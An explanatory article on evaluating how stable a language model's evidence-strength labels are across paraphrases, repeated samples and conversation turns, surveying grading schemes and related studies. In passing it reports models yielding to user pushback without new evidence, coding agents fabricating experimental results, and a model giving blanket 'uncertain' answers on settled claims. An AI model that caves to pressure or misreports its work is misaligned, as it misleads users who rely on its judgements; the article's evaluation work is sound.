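# Measuring the stability of a language model's evidential-status labels across paraphrases and turns

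## What evidential-status labels are and what it means for them to be stable

An evidential-status label is a category for how well the evidence supports a claim, such as established, contested or speculative. When a user asks for one, a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can label almost any factual statement. The label is useful only if it depends on the claim and the evidence for it. But language models produce text by sampling, and their output also depends on phrasing and on earlier parts of the conversation, so the same claim can get different labels for reasons unrelated to the evidence. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator has to collect many labels for the same claims and compare them, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which comparisons are fair.

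### The three labels

A claim is *established* when several independent lines of good evidence support it and the people who study the subject largely agree. One example is the claim that human activities have caused global warming. *DeflectBench* (2026), a set of 80 short claims for testing whether language models argue fallaciously, lists it under factual truths.

A claim is *contested* when there is substantial evidence about it but the findings conflict, or specialists draw opposite conclusions from the same findings. One example is the claim that drought was the main cause of the Bronze Age collapse, when several states around the eastern Mediterranean fell in about 1200 BC. Archaeologists have long argued over the cause, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses it as a sample question for detecting models that present disputed matters as settled.

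A claim is *speculative* when there is little direct evidence for or against it and the case for it rests on theory or analogy. An example is "Microbes live in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa," since nobody has sampled that ocean.

The last two labels, "contested" and "speculative", are easy to confuse because both can mean "uncertain". They differ in how much evidence there is. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask the UN climate panel's authors to judge evidence (its type, amount, quality and consistency) separately from agreement among experts. The Bronze Age claim has plenty of evidence but low agreement, while the Europa claim has almost no evidence for experts to agree on. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for checking the claims in papers under peer review, makes a similar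 distinction. A claim is "unverified" when the evidence is too thin for a conclusion, and "questioned" when the evidence on both sides is equally strong. The difference matters to readers because they can read up on both sides of a contested claim, but there may be nothing to read yet about a speculative one.

A claim that the evidence has refuted fits none of the three labels, though its negation may well be established.

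### Why readers of AI-written research depend on them

Someone who asks a model to summarise forty papers instead of reading them sees the claims but not the evidence behind them. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) describes how a fluent summary can mislead such a reader by presenting a gain on one benchmark as a general capability, or a single method paper as the consensus of a field. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) calls the general pattern "claim drift", in which the text ends up asserting a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

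A claim can have a source without having enough support. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) reports an audit of a single AI-assisted manuscript in which all 167 registered claims had linked evidence. Auditors examined a random sample of 30 claims and judged the evidence sufficient for 10. Readers also cannot simply trust an AI agent's account of its own work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases that the benchmark's creators inspected.

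An AI system wrote all but one section of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper on a method for training neural networks. In the remaining section, the human researchers warn that AI assistance can make a project look more settled than it is, and say they asked the system to weaken or delete claims that rested on incomplete evidence. In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) propose making this practice systematic by having research systems record whether each claim is still speculative, has observational support or has survived independent replication. These practices assume that the model's judgement of a claim's status is worth recording.

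### Status, truth and confidence

A label describes the state of the evidence, and a claim can be true while the evidence for it is thin. For example, the claim that there are microbes in Europa's ocean is speculative today, even if it is true.

Well-supported claims that turn out to be false are common enough in medicine for researchers to keep lists of them. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, compiled a large set of clinical claims and, where possible, labelled strength of evidence and truth separately. The set includes 395 once-standard practices that a randomized trial later overturned. Nearly all of them carry the top evidence grade and the truth label "false". The grades reconstruct how strong the support appeared before the reversal, and some of those practices probably had weaker evidence than their standing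 suggested. Still, where the earlier evidence was strong, "established" was the right label at the time, and an evaluator who marks it wrong is judging it by later evidence. A *reference label*, the label that the evidence warrants and against which an evaluator scores a model's accuracy, therefore always needs a date.

An evidential-status label also differs from the model's confidence in its own answer. A claim can be new to the model but established in the literature, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a model can have good reason to be unsure of a well-documented fact. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the scientific consensus supports or refutes claims from expert-curated databases, with "uncertain" as a third option. The claims included 85 from nuclear physics about whether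 a particular nucleus has a long-lived excited state, all of them settled in the experts' table. Without access to any papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" on 95% of these 85 claims, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 7%.

The literature was the same for both models, so the gap between 95% and 7% can only come from the models. Ai and colleagues had deliberately kept the claims obscure by discarding those that a small model could reliably answer from memory, and the few answers Claude did commit to matched the experts' labels. "Uncertain" was defensible as a report on what Claude knew, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it to mean that physicists disagree.

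The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. The climate panel uses it to mean a judgement about evidence and agreement, which is close to what evidential status means here, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. Machine-learning researchers usually use it to mean the probability that a model assigns to its own answer.

### The requirement, and what may vary

The requirement for stability is short: same claim and same evidence, same label. Both conditions need some pinning down.

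Two sentences make the same claim when they assert the same thing with the same strength and scope. "The Bronze Age collapse happened mainly because of drought" restates the claim above. "Drought contributed to the Bronze Age collapse" is a weaker claim that many more archaeologists would accept, so a model may be right to label it differently. Li treats a claim as a hypothesis asserted at a certain strength and within certain bounds, and on that view changing the strength alone changes the claim.

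Keeping the evidence the same is harder when the model can search. Ai and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 406 molecular biology claims, once with a single expert reference abstract for each claim and once with five abstracts from a search engine. Its verdicts matched the experts' labels 60.3% of the time with the reference abstract and 52.2% with the search results. So what the model reads affects its verdicts, and if a later search returns different papers, it may change a label for a good reason. An evaluator testing stability therefore turns search off or supplies the same documents every time.

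With the claim and the evidence fixed, three things can still vary:

- The *wording* is one phrasing of the claim, either the original or a paraphrase.
- A *draw* is one answer sampled from the model for one wording in a fresh conversation. Asking the identical question twice gives two draws, and their labels can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
- The *turn* is the point in the conversation at which the model gives the label. By the fifth turn the user may have changed the subject, asked for a second look or flatly disagreed.

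A model can be stable in one of these respects and unstable in another. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models as judges that grade text, for example as safe or unsafe. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 2% of its verdicts, the lowest rate of the nine, when the researchers repeated the question, added a random string to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments. Under sustained pressure over several turns, it changed 44%, the fourth-highest rate.

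A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to stability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used the internal states of 12 models to estimate how strongly each model supports a claim and how well that support holds up when the claim is considered alongside other propositions the model does not reject. For the median model, strength of support accounted for less than half of the variation in how well it held up, in all three subject areas tested. This kind of stability differs from the stability of a label in a model's output, but the result gives some reason to measure label stability directly rather than infer it from how confident a model seems.

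### The one change that should move a label

New evidence should be able to change a label. If a user pastes in a credible report that a probe has found living cells in a plume from Europa, "speculative" is no longer the right label. A *warranted update* is a change of label justified by new evidence in the conversation, and evaluators should not count it as instability. *Pushback* is a user turn that disputes the label without giving new evidence, and it should not change the label.

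Models often fail to distinguish the two. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessments, whose expert authors rate their confidence in their findings from low to very high, and asked models to pick the right rating for each claim. Mistral-7B, a small open model, chose the experts' rating for 52.9% of the claims when the prompt contained only the claim, but for just 4.3% when the prompt also had the user say that leading climate scientists disagreed with that rating.

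The user's vague remark that experts disagree does not seem to justify abandoning nearly every correct answer. The user named no scientist, cited no finding, and always argued for a rating at the far end of the scale. The remark might still count as slight evidence, which could justify a small change in the model's answer.

### How to lay out the data

An evaluator can store every label in one table, where *L*(*i*, *w*, *r*, *t*) is the label that the model gives to claim *i* at turn *t* of the *r*-th fresh conversation that opens with wording *w*. Wording 0 is the original, wordings 1, 2 and 3 are paraphrases, and turn 1 is the model's first answer. The reference label, Ref(*i*), depends only on the claim as long as the evidence and the date stay fixed.

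A model is stable on claim *i* if *L*(*i*, *w*, *r*, *t*) is the same for every *w*, *r* and *t* until new evidence enters the conversation. It is accurate if *L*(*i*, *w*, *r*, *t*) equals Ref(*i*), and neither property implies the other.

Each wording needs its own fresh conversation, so labels for different wordings always come from different draws as well. When *L*(3, 0, 1, 1) and *L*(3, 2, 1, 1) disagree, the paraphrase may be responsible, or the model may have given a different answer by chance. The evaluator needs repeated draws of the same wording to judge which is more likely.

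### Ten claims and three models

The following invented data set is small enough to work through by hand. It has ten claims, and the reference label is established for claims 1 to 5, contested for 6 to 8, and speculative for 9 and 10. Each claim has an original wording and three paraphrases, and each of three models labels every wording once, at the first turn.

The "constant" model gives the label "contested" every time. Real models can come close. When Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 models to grade clinical evidence, six gave no usable set of grades, some because they used only one grade and others because they did not follow the answer format. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on any measure that counts only changes.

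The "fixed" model also gives each claim the same label under all four wordings, but its labels differ from claim to claim. It labels seven claims correctly, but it labels contested claims 7 and 8 as established and speculative claim 10 as contested.

The "varying" model correctly labels three of the four wordings of every claim. It labels the remaining wording "contested" when the reference label is "established" or "speculative", and "established" when the reference label is "contested". The mislabeled wording is the original for claims 5 and 8 and a paraphrase for the other eight claims.

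In the table, E stands for established, C for contested and S for speculative. Bold type marks a label that differs from the reference label.

| Claim | Reference | Constant, all four wordings | Fixed, all four wordings | Varying, original | Varying, paraphrase 1 | Varying, paraphrase 2 | Varying, paraphrase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | E | **C** | E | E | **C** | E | E |
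| 2 | E | **C** | E | E | E | **C** | E |
| 3 | E | **C** | E | E | E | E | **C** |
| 4 | E | **C** | E | E | **C** | E | E |
| 5 | E | **C** | E | **C** | E | E | E |
| 6 | C | C | C | C | C | **E** | C |
| 7 | C | C | **E** | C | C | C | **E** |
| 8 | C | C | **E** | **E** | C | C | C |
| 9 | S | **C** | S | S | **C** | S | S |
| 10 | S | **C** | **C** | S | S | **C** | S |

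## Choosing the claims, the label scale and the reference labels

An evaluator starts with a list of claims and a reference label for each. The evaluator needs the reference labels to tell whether a model's stable labels are correct, but not to count label changes. The choice of claims and label scale also affects how many labels change.

### Where reference labels come from

In medicine the usual source is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers use it to rate the certainty of the evidence about one outcome, such as whether a drug reduces deaths, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for serious problems in any of five areas: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies covered different patients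 or treatments from those in question), imprecision and reporting bias. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large.

GRADE has spread beyond medicine. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of AI systems that route each input to a suitable model, adapts GRADE's five domains to machine learning. Claims that one approach outperforms another started at low certainty because each study had picked its own baselines, and all of them ended at low or very low certainty.

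People still do most of this rating. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an official tool that the GRADE Working Group is building, which applies explicit decision rules under human oversight. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, judged that no AI tool for evidence synthesis was yet trustworthy, affordable and easy enough for widespread use. If a language model assigns the reference labels, the evaluation may measure only how far two models agree.

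Author teams for the UN climate panel (IPCC) judge evidence and agreement separately, then combine them into one of five confidence levels. The final reports contain hardly any statements with "very low" confidence.

Task forces grade recommendations, which makes their labels harder to use. The US Preventive Services Task Force grades preventive services A, B, C, D or I, and the grade combines the certainty of the evidence with the size of the benefit. A "D" means the panel is at least moderately certain the service has no net benefit, while an "I" means the evidence is insufficient to judge. The American Heart Association rates the strength of a recommendation and the level of evidence on separate scales, and only the level of evidence is suitable as a reference label.

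The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) also convenes expert panels to classify hazards. Each panel reviews the studies on an exposure and classifies it as "carcinogenic to humans" (Group 1), "probably" carcinogenic (2A), "possibly" carcinogenic (2B) or "not classifiable" (3).

None of these scales separates contested from speculative claims, because a low rating can come from conflicting studies or from a lack of studies. The evaluator has to read the reasons behind the rating. A workable mapping looks like this:

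| Scale | Safest match for "established" | What separates "contested" from "speculative" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRADE certainty | High | Whether reviewers lowered the rating for inconsistency, or for imprecision and indirectness |
| IPCC confidence | Very high | Whether agreement is low despite ample evidence, or the evidence itself is limited |
| Task-force letter | A | Whether an "I" rests on conflicting studies or on missing ones |
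| IARC group | 1 | The panel's written summary of the human and animal studies |

The middle levels, such as GRADE's "moderate", need a decision claim by claim. The evaluator should make it before seeing any model's answers.

### Why every label needs a date

Reference labels go out of date at different speeds. A GRADE rating can change with the next large trial, whereas the IPCC reassesses its subject every six or seven years. IARC placed coffee in Group 2B in 1991 and moved it to Group 3 in 2016. A model's training data probably includes text from both periods, so the model could give either answer and a source would support it.

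The evaluator should record the date on which the reviewers stopped collecting studies, which can be a year or more before publication, and then prompt the model for the state of the evidence as of that date. If a major study has appeared since, the evaluator can relabel the claim or drop it. If a model's training data end before the reference date, a label scored as wrong may have been right when those data ended. Such claims can stay in the stability test, but the evaluator needs to report accuracy on them separately.

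### When the experts disagree

Disagreement among labellers tends to concentrate in particular cases. In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, clinicians rated the risk described in synthetic patient journal entries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.12 for the 42 entries they felt least confident about and 1.0 for the 21 they felt most confident about. Suicide risk assessment is very different from evidence grading, but the same pattern seems likely wherever people sort borderline cases into categories.

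A majority vote hides disagreement among experts. Suppose three of five experts call a claim "contested" and two call it "speculative". After a vote, a model that answers "speculative" scores zero, even though two of the experts chose the same label. The evaluator can instead keep the full distribution of labels and score each answer by the share of experts who chose it, here 0.6 for "contested" and 0.4 for "speculative". A simpler option is to report accuracy separately for claims on which the experts were unanimous and claims on which they split.

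Adjudication is a third option. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a guideline-writing system in which two AI agents rate the certainty of each outcome in parallel, and human experts step in when the ratings differ. Adjudication produces a single label, but the evaluator should still record that the claim needed it.

Disagreement over which label a claim should get does not by itself make the claim contested. Specialists may disagree only over whether a small body of evidence supports any conclusion yet. They may also all agree that a question is contested.

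### How well models state evidence grades

Tayebi Arasteh's clinical study is the largest test so far of whether models can state such grades. Tayebi Arasteh mapped the grades of 20,611 claims onto four levels and tested 22 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 3,093 of the claims. The median accuracy of the stated grades was 22.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Showing the models two examples of each grade did not help (21.8%).

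The 22.2% covers only 16 models because it leaves out the six that gave no usable grades. The 21.8% covers 15. To stay in the comparison, a model had to give a readable grade for at least half of the claims and could not use any one grade for more than 80% of its readable answers. This rule makes sense for a study of whether stated grades carry information, but in a stability study it would leave out the models that are most stable and often wrong. It would also have left out a model that always answered "low", which would have been right 48.5% of the time because 1,501 of the test claims have that reference grade. The best of the 16 models was right 38.8% of the time.

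The reference labels also have weaknesses. About 96% of them come from Trialstreamer, an automated database of randomized trials. Software estimated each trial's risk of bias, and Tayebi Arasteh graded the best-scoring quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the rest "very low". These grades rank trials against each other, and a model that sees only a one-sentence finding has little chance of guessing a trial's rank. The mapping of task-force letters also grades both "D" and "I" as "very low", so 19 claims that the evidence counts against get the same grade as 49 that don't yet have enough evidence to judge.

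The texts of the overturned medical practices, which make up 395 of the 513 claims graded "high", also give reason to doubt that label. The one example that the paper prints in full, about lockable boxes for pesticides, reports the trial in which the boxes failed and then calls the result a reversal. Given that text, a model would be right not to grade the evidence for the boxes as "high". The near-chance result is therefore probably due to the labels as well as the models.

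It is also weak evidence about frontier models, because the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters and all were open-weight. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, asked GPT-5 to rate the quality of evidence behind systematic reviews from Cochrane, a network that publishes them, on a five-level scale. GPT-5 matched the reference label 38.8% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 32.1%. These reference labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o extracted them from the abstracts, and the researchers checked 100 of the resulting question-and-answer pairs by hand and found 86 fully consistent with the source.

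Models seem to do better when they are given the study itself. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appraised papers on microbes and cancer about as well as specialists, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano sometimes misinterpreted methodological terms and gave the evidence lower ratings.

The closest test of more recent frontier models uses probabilities instead of labels. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol biological hypotheses, each with up to 16 related experimental results, and asked how likely each hypothesis was to be true. A held-out experiment supported half of the hypotheses. The researchers scored the answers by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated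 probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A constant answer of 50% scores 0.25, and neither model did significantly better. Yet given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Opus 5 would assign the supported one the higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%.

Both models ranked hypotheses usefully but gave them probabilities that were too low overall. If the same happens with labels, a frontier model could order claims well by strength of evidence and still draw the line between "established" and "contested" in the wrong place. Clear definitions might partly correct this, but when Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the ranking got worse.

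### How many labels, and what they mean

CalBrief, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, isolates the effect of the number of labels. It contains 96 conclusions drawn from 16 small collections of papers. Human annotators marked 61 of them "moderate" and 35 "weak". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash labelled all 96, first with those two options and then with "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" added.

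The measure was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A label's F1 score combines the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct with the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. Always answering "moderate" is correct for 63.5% of the conclusions but has a macro-F1 of only 0.387, because it never identifies a weak one.

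The models averaged 0.530 with two options and 0.223 with four. Much of the drop came from the scoring, because the reference labels still had two values and every "uncertain" counted as an error. When the researchers merged the two extra labels into "weak" afterward, Claude Sonnet's best result rose from 0.270 to 0.647, above its two-option score of 0.555. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash also recovered, but only to slightly below their two-option scores (0.608 against 0.622, and 0.513 against 0.550). Claude, at least, must have given its hedged answers mostly to the weaker conclusions.

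Merging labels can also remove label changes, but it can't create them, because two answers with the same label still match afterward. In the ten-claim example of the previous section, the varying model changes its label on all ten claims. Merging "contested" and "speculative" into "not established" reduces this to eight, because on claims 9 and 10 the model switched only between the two merged labels. Accuracy also rises, from seven correct claims to eight for the fixed model and from three to five for the constant model. Flip rates from scales with different numbers of labels are therefore not comparable unless the evaluator first merges the finer scale to match the coarser one.

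Definitions matter too, though the evidence is more mixed. Rewording the definitions in the four-option prompt changed macro-F1 by less than 0.04 for each model. The rules for applying labels had a much larger effect. CalBrief's annotators did not downgrade a conclusion for being narrow if the evidence supported it within its stated scope. Fu and colleagues' automated pipeline did downgrade conclusions for missing evidence outside that scope, and it agreed with the annotators on only 2 of the 61 "moderate" conclusions.

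Familiar words can also have unfamiliar definitions. In the scheme of Ai and colleagues, "uncertain" means that relevant evidence exists but does not settle the claim. A substantive absence of evidence falls under "refute", so the claim about microbes on Europa would count as refuted. A model given only the label names has no definitions to follow and may interpret the labels differently from one conversation to the next.

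### ClimateX and what public labels give away

Researchers have used the IPCC's labels this way since 2023. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 sentences that end with a confidence level in brackets, removed the level and asked models to supply it. On a test set of 300, GPT-4 labelled 47.0% correctly with four worked examples in the prompt, and three volunteers without climate expertise labelled 36.2% correctly. GPT-4 correctly labelled only 5 of the 50 "low" confidence statements.

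In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, the same team (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested newer models on the same data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7%, hardly more than GPT-4 two years earlier, and 89.3% with web search. The team attributes the increase to better access to evidence, but the sentences are online with their labels, so a search could also have found the answers directly. Models may also remember the labels from training. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 distinguished the levels about twice as well for the report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended as for the two later ones, though those also cover different topics.

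Memorised labels are a particular problem for stability tests because the model may reproduce the label for the original sentence but not for its paraphrase. The label then changes for a reason unrelated to how the model assesses evidence. Using new wordings throughout, or claims graded after the model's training ended, reduces the problem.

A model can infer the label from a claim's wording even if it doesn't remember the claim. OpenAI's o3 model declined to label the 300 statements directly and eventually wrote a short program that used keywords, choosing "high" for sentences containing "very likely" and "medium" for "suggest". The program scored 40.7%, better than the volunteers. Tayebi Arasteh likewise found that a classifier using only the words of the clinical claims recovered their grades better than one using the models' internal states. It is better to pick claims without hedges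 than to delete the hedges, because deleting them changes the strength of the claim and therefore the reference label.

In the 2025 study, Lacombe and colleagues also varied the prompt template and found the results "largely unchanged". This suggests that average accuracy is stable across templates, but individual labels can still change. In the ten-claim example, the varying model labels eight, seven, seven and eight claims correctly under its four wordings, yet its label changes on every claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy ranged from 35.7% to 45.0% as the researchers changed how much it could reason before answering, so an evaluator should fix that setting along with the prompt.

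### Picking the claims and writing the prompt

Each label should apply to about a third of the claims, because otherwise a model can appear accurate and stable by giving the most common label nearly every time. In the climate data of Koneru and colleagues, 53.9% of the claims have the reference label "high" and 1.7% have "low". The smallest model they tested, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% both with and without a user citing experts who disagreed. The simplest explanation is that it answered "high" nearly every time. Skewed labels also distort agreement coefficients. Drawing claims from several sources helps with balance, since a single source may lack a whole category. For example, the review of routing systems mentioned above would supply no established claims about which approach performs best.

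The set also needs claims near the boundaries between labels. Textbook facts rarely change label under any wording, so a list of them would make most models look stable. Claims on which experts disagree and claims with a middle grade are good candidates. Wang and Chen found that GPT-4o-mini made 101 errors on heart-association recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion, and 3 on those with the strongest evidence. An evaluator should mark the borderline claims in advance and report them separately, because the overall flip rate depends heavily on how many of them the set contains.

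The prompt should define each of the three labels in one sentence, give the reference date and specify that the label describes the published evidence, not the model's own confidence. It should be identical across claims, wordings and models. Refuted claims need a fourth label or must be excluded.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some answers contain no label. The studies above handle them in four ways, and each way would bias a stability measurement differently:

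- In the 2023 ClimateX study, Lacombe and colleagues left such answers, including "I don't know", out of the scores.
- Wang and Chen counted invalid answers as wrong.
- Tayebi Arasteh excluded a whole model if more than half of its answers were unreadable.
- Koneru and colleagues avoided the issue by computing the probability of each answer option and taking the most likely one. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, and it produces a label even where the model would have refused.

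Leaving refusals out is the riskiest choice when measuring stability. Suppose a model labels both wordings of 90 claims and changes its label on 9 of them, then labels one wording and refuses the other on 10 more claims. Its flip rate is 10% if the refusals are left out and 19% if moving from a label to a refusal counts as a change. A user who got a label yesterday and a refusal today would surely call that a change.

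The table of labels should therefore have two extra values, "refused" and "unreadable". They need to be separate because an unreadable answer may be the fault of the program that extracts the labels. A program that searches for "low" will also find it in "very low", so Tayebi Arasteh checked for the longer phrase first. The same error can occur with the labels used here, because "uncontested" contains "contested" and "not established" contains "established". Asking for a single word and reading a sample of the answers by hand catches most such errors. The evaluator can then report how often each extra value occurs and give the flip rate with and without them.

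## Writing paraphrases and checking that they keep the claim's meaning

The evaluator needs several wordings of each claim. If a paraphrase changes the claim's meaning, the evaluator may count a justified change of label as instability.

### Why evidential claims need a stricter check

Small changes in tone or certainty can easily change a claim's evidential-status label, though they rarely change the answer to an ordinary factual question. For example, many studies have found that coffee drinkers develop Parkinson's disease less often, but researchers disagree about whether coffee is the reason. So "coffee reduces the risk of Parkinson's disease" is contested, while "coffee has been reported to reduce the risk" is established, because the reports exist. The label for "coffee may reduce the risk" depends on whether "may" means that an effect is possible, which few would dispute, or that there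 probably is one.

Language models often change how certain a claim sounds when they paraphrase it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases, depending on the model, expressed more or less certainty than the original. Another language model compared the paraphrases with the originals and counted even slight differences, so many of the changes would not move a claim from one label to another. When paraphrasing findings or rewriting them as news, three of the five models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

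Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty reduced the average share of distorted paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%. With these instructions, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced across the paraphrases, but an evaluator needs each individual pair to match.

### What a paraphrase must keep

Suppose the original claim is "Drinking coffee every day lowers men's risk of Parkinson's disease." A good paraphrase is "In men, a daily coffee habit reduces the chance of developing Parkinson's disease." The two sentences share few words, but anyone who accepts one has to accept the other. A paraphrase has to keep six properties of the original claim, and each rewrite below changes one of them.

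| Property | Bad paraphrase | What is different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modality | Drinking coffee every day may lower men's risk of Parkinson's disease. | The effect is only possible |
| Scope | Drinking coffee every day lowers people's risk of Parkinson's disease. | The claim now needs evidence about women too |
| Quantity | Drinking coffee every day halves men's risk of Parkinson's disease. | The claim now gives the size of the effect |
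| Causal wording | Men who drink coffee every day have a lower risk of Parkinson's disease. | Coffee need not be the cause |
| Attribution | Researchers have reported that drinking coffee every day lowers men's risk of Parkinson's disease. | The claim is now about what researchers reported |
| Date | On the evidence available in 1990, drinking coffee every day lowers men's risk of Parkinson's disease. | The label must now describe the evidence of 1990 |

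Attributing a claim to the user can also cause trouble. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes. Accuracy was higher when X was true than when it was false, by 28 percentage points for "I believe" and 50 for "I vaguely remember", but for "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower. Confirming a belief is a different task from labelling evidence, but the result is a good reason to keep phrases such as "I read online that" out of the wordings.

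### The claim, the instruction and the definitions

An evaluator can reword three parts of the prompt: the claim, the instruction to label it, and the definitions of the labels. If the evaluator rewords more than one at a time, they can't tell which rewording changed the label.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave models 880 items to judge, each under two differently worded instructions, and kept the item's text character-for-character identical. An automated audit confirmed that both instructions allowed the same answers, that neither reversed what an answer meant, that both used vocabulary from the same task, and that the two were not near-copies. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, had an instruction that reversed "yes" and "no", which inflated disagreement for every model. It is easy to make the same mistake when paraphrasing a question about evidential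 status, for example by replacing "Is this claim established?" with "Is this claim still open to doubt?"

Paraphrased instructions are quicker to check than paraphrased claims because there are fewer of them. The 880 items use only 40 pairs of instructions, which one person can read in an afternoon, whereas 300 claims with three paraphrases each give 900 pairs. Reading the instruction pairs is still necessary. As Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge, their audit can't show that "factually correct" and "accurate" set the same standard for a model, and no independent reviewer scored the 40 pairs.

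Rewording the definitions is riskier because it can move the boundary between two labels. If one version defines "established" by agreement among specialists and another by the number of independent studies, the correct label for some claims will differ between the two versions. It is safer to keep the definitions fixed in the main test and vary them in a separate experiment.

### Filtering the candidates

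In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a filtering procedure to test whether models answer reworded questions consistently. The procedure needs some changes to work for claims.

One method starts by having GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question. Each request includes a randomly chosen tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or polite. Some of these don't suit claims, because a "confident" tone can make a claim sound more certain and turning a statement into a question removes the assertion. A better starting point is the prompt that *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used to paraphrase sentences for a study of how language models represent meaning. Its instructions are to preserve the strength and scope of claims. For example, "may" must not become "will", "some" must not become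 "most", and hedged claims must stay hedged.

Each paraphrase should start from the original wording, not from another paraphrase. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, the share with raised certainty grew from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

The next step removes near-copies by setting a ceiling on lexical overlap, which is the number of words the two texts share divided by the length of the shorter one. Faghih and colleagues keep only paraphrases with an overlap below 0.8. The original coffee claim has ten words. The bad paraphrase with "may lower" shares nine of them, so its overlap is 0.9 and it fails. The good paraphrase shares only "coffee", "of", "Parkinson's" and "disease", so its overlap is 0.4 and it passes. Changing "reduces" to "may reduce" in the good paraphrase weakens the claim but leaves the overlap at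 0.4, so the ceiling ensures varied wording but doesn't protect the meaning.

A model judge then compares each surviving candidate with the original. Faghih and colleagues ask GPT-4.1-mini whether the two have the same intent and meaning, with no constraints added or removed, and accept only "yes" or "no". For claims, the evaluator can add the six properties to this prompt and ask a separate question about certainty. Belem and colleagues show their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, both texts without revealing which is the original. They ask it to rate on a five-point scale which text expresses more certainty, then repeat the question with the order swapped. Its ratings correlated at 0.47 with the consensus of human annotators, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator, so the judge is at least as good as a typical person. However, people agreed only weakly with each other (about 0.25, where 0 is chance),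 so small shifts in certainty may have no clear right answer.

The judge needs testing too, because some models answer "yes" to almost anything. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words like "might" and "probably", such as whether something that will probably happen is certain to happen. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.455.

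GPT-5.4-mini could still serve as a judge. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and much of the difficulty came from negated questions such as "Is it false that...?" On the questions without negation, GPT-5.4-mini rejected 89% of the invalid inferences and accepted 67% of the valid ones. A filter with that pattern would reject good paraphrases more often than it accepted bad ones, which is the safer error. An evaluator can measure the same two rates for a judge on 50 pairs known to match in meaning and 50 known to differ.

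On a set of school maths problems, requiring two judges to approve each paraphrase instead of one raised the filter's agreement with human annotators from 92.4% to about 97.7%, but fewer paraphrases passed. An average of 8.44 per problem passed with GPT-4.1-mini as the only judge, 7.30 when GPT-5 also had to approve, and 4.37 when GPT-5.4-mini did.

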